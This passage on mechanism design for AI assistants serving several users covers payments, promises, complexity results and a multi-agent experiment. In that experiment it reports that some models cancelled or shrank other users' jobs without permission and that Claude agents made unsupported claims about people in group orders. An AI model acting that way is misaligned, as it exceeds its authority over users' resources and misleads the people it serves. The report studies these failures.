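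Any payment between 1 and 4 would keep Ana honest, but 2 is the amount Ben loses when he misses his football match. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism charges people for the loss they cause others, and *Automated Design of Affine Maximizer Mechanisms in Dynamic Settings* (2024) describes it as the well-understood solution when the aim is to maximise total welfare. The mechanism assumes that we can express payoffs in money and that a pound is worth the same to everybody. The second assumption is hard to defend if Ben is much richer than Ana.

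Ana may also object, because her average payoff falls from 2.5 to 1, while Ben's rises from 0 to 2. But if she is keen with probability only 1/4, payments raise her average payoff from 0 to 0.5, because without them the assistant would always book football. Ben still gets 2 every time.

Zhang and Sandholm point out that the assistant can enforce any plan if the payments can be large enough and it always learns whether people were honest and obedient. In a smaller version of their bargaining game, such payments raised the best total from 0.82 to 42, after subtracting what the mediator paid out.

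Promises about the future can partly replace money. Suppose Ana and Ben spend two evenings together, and chance decides separately each evening whether Ana is keen on a concert. The assistant asks her only on the first evening. If she says "keen", it books the concert that evening and football the next. If she says "lukewarm", it books football first and the concert second.

| Ana on the first evening | Her payoff if she says "keen" | Her payoff if she says "lukewarm" |
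|---|---|---|
| Keen | 4 | 2.5 |
| Lukewarm | 1 | 2.5 |

She therefore answers honestly, and the expected total for both evenings is 5.25, compared with 5 if the assistant always books the concert. A more lenient rule, under which the assistant books a second concert with probability 0.6 after "keen", raises the total to 5.4 without tempting a lukewarm Ana to lie.

This works because Ana doesn't yet know how she will feel on the second evening. If her keenness never changed, both types would want as many concerts as possible, and the assistant would learn nothing from the promise. So promises can help an assistant learn about moods, but it may need to use money to learn about lasting preferences.

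### Where long interactions become hard

Rules that link several decisions belong to dynamic mechanism design. *On the Complexity of Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Papadimitriou, Pierrakos and colleagues, 2014) considers one of the simplest cases, in which a company sells a customer one phone now and a second in three years. The customer knows what the first phone is worth to them, but has only probabilities for the value of the second. Finding the deterministic pricing rule that earns the most is strongly NP-hard, which means it is hard even when all the numbers involved are small.

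The proof encodes the problem of selecting as many points in a network as possible without selecting two that are connected. Each point becomes a type of customer, and the company can offer each type a more profitable or a less profitable pair of prices. If two points are connected, offering each type its more profitable pair would give one of them a reason to pose as the other.

If the company may randomize, a linear program finds the best rule in polynomial time for any number of sales and a fixed number of independent customers. A customer might lose by lying once but gain by lying twice, so the program has to account for combinations of lies, and there are exponentially many. Papadimitriou and colleagues avoid listing them by building a step-by-step calculation of the best lie into the program.

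The phone company's decisions don't affect what the customer will want later, but an assistant's often do. Zhang and Conitzer study a more general case in which one person sees and reports the state, and the other party takes actions that may change it in any way. They give an algorithm, with or without payments, that runs in polynomial time when the number of steps is fixed. However, with ten states and five actions, there are 125,000 possible histories of three steps and about 10¹⁷ of ten.

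For long horizons, it is NP-hard to guarantee more than 7/8 of the best achievable value. If the assistant and the person had the same payoff, the person would report honestly and the problem would be an ordinary MDP, solvable in polynomial time. It would also be an MDP if the assistant could see the state directly. The extra difficulty therefore requires both private information and conflicting payoffs, but it arises even though only one person has private information.

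Zhang and Conitzer also show that rules without memory, which are good enough in an MDP, can be arbitrarily worse than rules with memory when people are strategic, and that the best rule without memory is just as hard to approximate. Such a rule couldn't, for example, take into account that Ana had the concert yesterday when deciding whether to give Ben his football match. If people care only about the present step, though, the best rule needs to remember only the previous state and action, and the time to compute it grows linearly with the horizon.

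The assistant must also keep its promises, even if the company that runs it later has a reason to change the assistant's rule. Papadimitriou and colleagues find that the revelation principle fails if the phone company can't sign a contract about the second sale, because a customer who reveals everything today will face a higher price in three years. The most profitable rule then needs at least three rounds of messages on the first day. An assistant that can't bind its future versions might face the same problem.

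The roles differ in what the designer has to compute and in what they assume about people:

| Role of the assistant | How hard it is to find a suitable policy | What it assumes about people |
|---|---|---|
| One more player | PPAD-hard, and NP-hard if the equilibrium has to be a good one | They all expect the same equilibrium |
| Announcing a policy | Polynomial for two-player tables, NP-hard with three players or private types | They believe the announcement and respond in their own interest |
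| Mediator | Polynomial in the game tree, exponential in the horizon | They also trust it with private reports and can reach it before each decision |
| Arranging payments or promises | Polynomial over a few steps for a fixed number of people, NP-hard to approximate over many | They can pay, or they care enough about the future |

### Learning from what people do for themselves

Lying becomes less attractive if people have to live with the choices they use to send a message. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues call a mechanism collegial if people earn enough of their reward through their own actions. The work that shows the assistant what people like then also benefits them directly. Person i chooses their own work τᵢ to maximise

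β · Rᵢ(τᵢ) + E[ Rᵢ(what the assistant does) ],

where β is the weight of the direct benefit.

If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M and β is greater than M, everyone has a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. For example, suppose each person demonstrates a single choice, which applies for five evenings, and the assistant decides what happens on the sixth. If rewards run from 0 to 4, a person who demonstrates anything other than their favourite loses at least 5 in total over the first five evenings, and can gain at most 4 on the sixth by influencing the assistant.

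When rewards needn't be whole numbers, β, the weight on the direct benefit, has to be greater than M/γ, where γ is the smallest difference between anyone's best and second-best reward. If M is 4 and Ana's two favourite options differ by only 0.1, β has to be more than 40. A smaller β can still help. For a vote with three people and three options, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues calculate that a third of all possible preferences give someone a reason to vote strategically if β = 0, but only a ninth do if β = 1.

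However, honesty may not be enough. In the concert example, both types of Ana would choose the concert for themselves, so the assistant would still book it every time.

Fickinger, Critch and colleagues partly address this by having people choose repeatedly and rewarding them for each option only the first time they pick it. People then pick options in order of preference, so the assistant learns their rankings. With m options, the best possible total is at most about √(m log m) times what this method achieves on average. For 100 options, that is a factor of about 21, ignoring constants. The guarantee is weak because a ranking doesn't show how strong someone's preferences are.

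The designer could also assume that people make random mistakes but never try to influence the assistant. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues make this assumption in part of their work. It turns the assistant's problem back into a POMDP but leaves the assistant open to manipulation.

### One shared assistant or one each

Ana and Ben could also have separate assistants that negotiate with each other. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared the two arrangements in 77 scenarios, using five language models. Each scenario involved several users whose requests competed for something scarce:

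- researchers shared an overnight budget for running AI jobs;
- programmers shared the machines that test their code before a release;
- patients needed urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic;
- groups of people shared a food order or a travel booking.

In one arrangement, a single agent received every user's requests. In the others, each user had their own agent, and the agents either could or couldn't message each other. Paliskara and colleagues usually ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement. The table shows how close two of Anthropic's models came to the best possible outcome when separate agents could message each other.

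| Task | Claude Opus 5: shared agent | Claude Opus 5: separate agents | Claude Sonnet 5: shared agent | Claude Sonnet 5: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the group orders, the shared agent respected one user's particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, about twice as often as the separate agents did.

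Without messages, the separate agents did even worse on the research budget, reaching 7% and 2%. At the clinic, however, where agents could also read shared notes about patients, Claude Opus 5 did better without direct messages (81.0% against 69.5% in the runs available for both conditions).

Some of the failures had little to do with conflicting interests. As teams sharing the research budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, somebody usually told the agent placing the order about the special request, but in a third to a half of cases the message wasn't yet in that agent's context when it ordered. Other failures look more like the result of conflicting interests. Some models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs several times per run without permission, and Claude agents made unsupported claims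 about people in more than half of the group orders.

The gap between shared and separate agents isn't inevitable. Adding a leader who ranked jobs by value let teams of four and eight beat the shared agent on the research budget, while each user kept their own agent. At the clinic, stricter instructions about booking urgent patients raised the separate Claude Opus 5 agents from 70.5% to 95.3%. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts at the group orders, Claude Opus 5 agents respected the request in 45.5% of cases without any changes, and in 73.1% when the system made them read all their messages before ordering.

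These experiments support giving one assistant everybody's information, but they don't test the main problem with doing so, which is that users may learn to exaggerate to get more from the assistant. The users' requests were part of each scenario, so this couldn't happen. In a real household, Ana might discover after a few weeks that everything she calls urgent gets done first.

### Will people play an equilibrium at all?

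All these designs rely on some prediction of how people will respond. If computers can't find an equilibrium in a reasonable time, Ana and Ben probably won't either, so equilibrium may be a poor predictor of what they will do.

Results about learning support the same conclusion. Garrido-Merchán discusses theorems showing that no learning rule is guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium in every game if each player adjusts without knowing the others' payoffs. Simple rules do lead to coarse correlated equilibria, but a game often has so many of these that the result does little to narrow down what the players will do.

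One reply is that worst-case hardness is a poor guide to how hard small games are. For example, we can work out without a computer that Ana, who is lukewarm about a concert, will claim to be keen if this gets her a ticket.

Another reply is that people don't always have to find the equilibrium themselves. A mediator's designer can compute the rule and explain it, so Ana only has to judge whether she could gain by lying or disobeying. This can still be difficult, because finding her best lie over many steps may be as hard as solving a POMDP. But if she can't find a profitable lie, she may as well be honest.

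A designer shouldn't rely on this, however. Someone can stumble on a useful lie by trial and error, or ask another AI system to look for one. A rule under which lying doesn't benefit the liar is safer than one under which a useful lie is just hard to find.

The objection therefore matters most when the assistant is just one more player, because its designer then has to guess which of many equilibria people will reach, if they reach any. When honesty is best whatever the others do, as with the payment of 2 for the concert, the designer can predict that Ana will be honest by assuming only that she understands her own interests.
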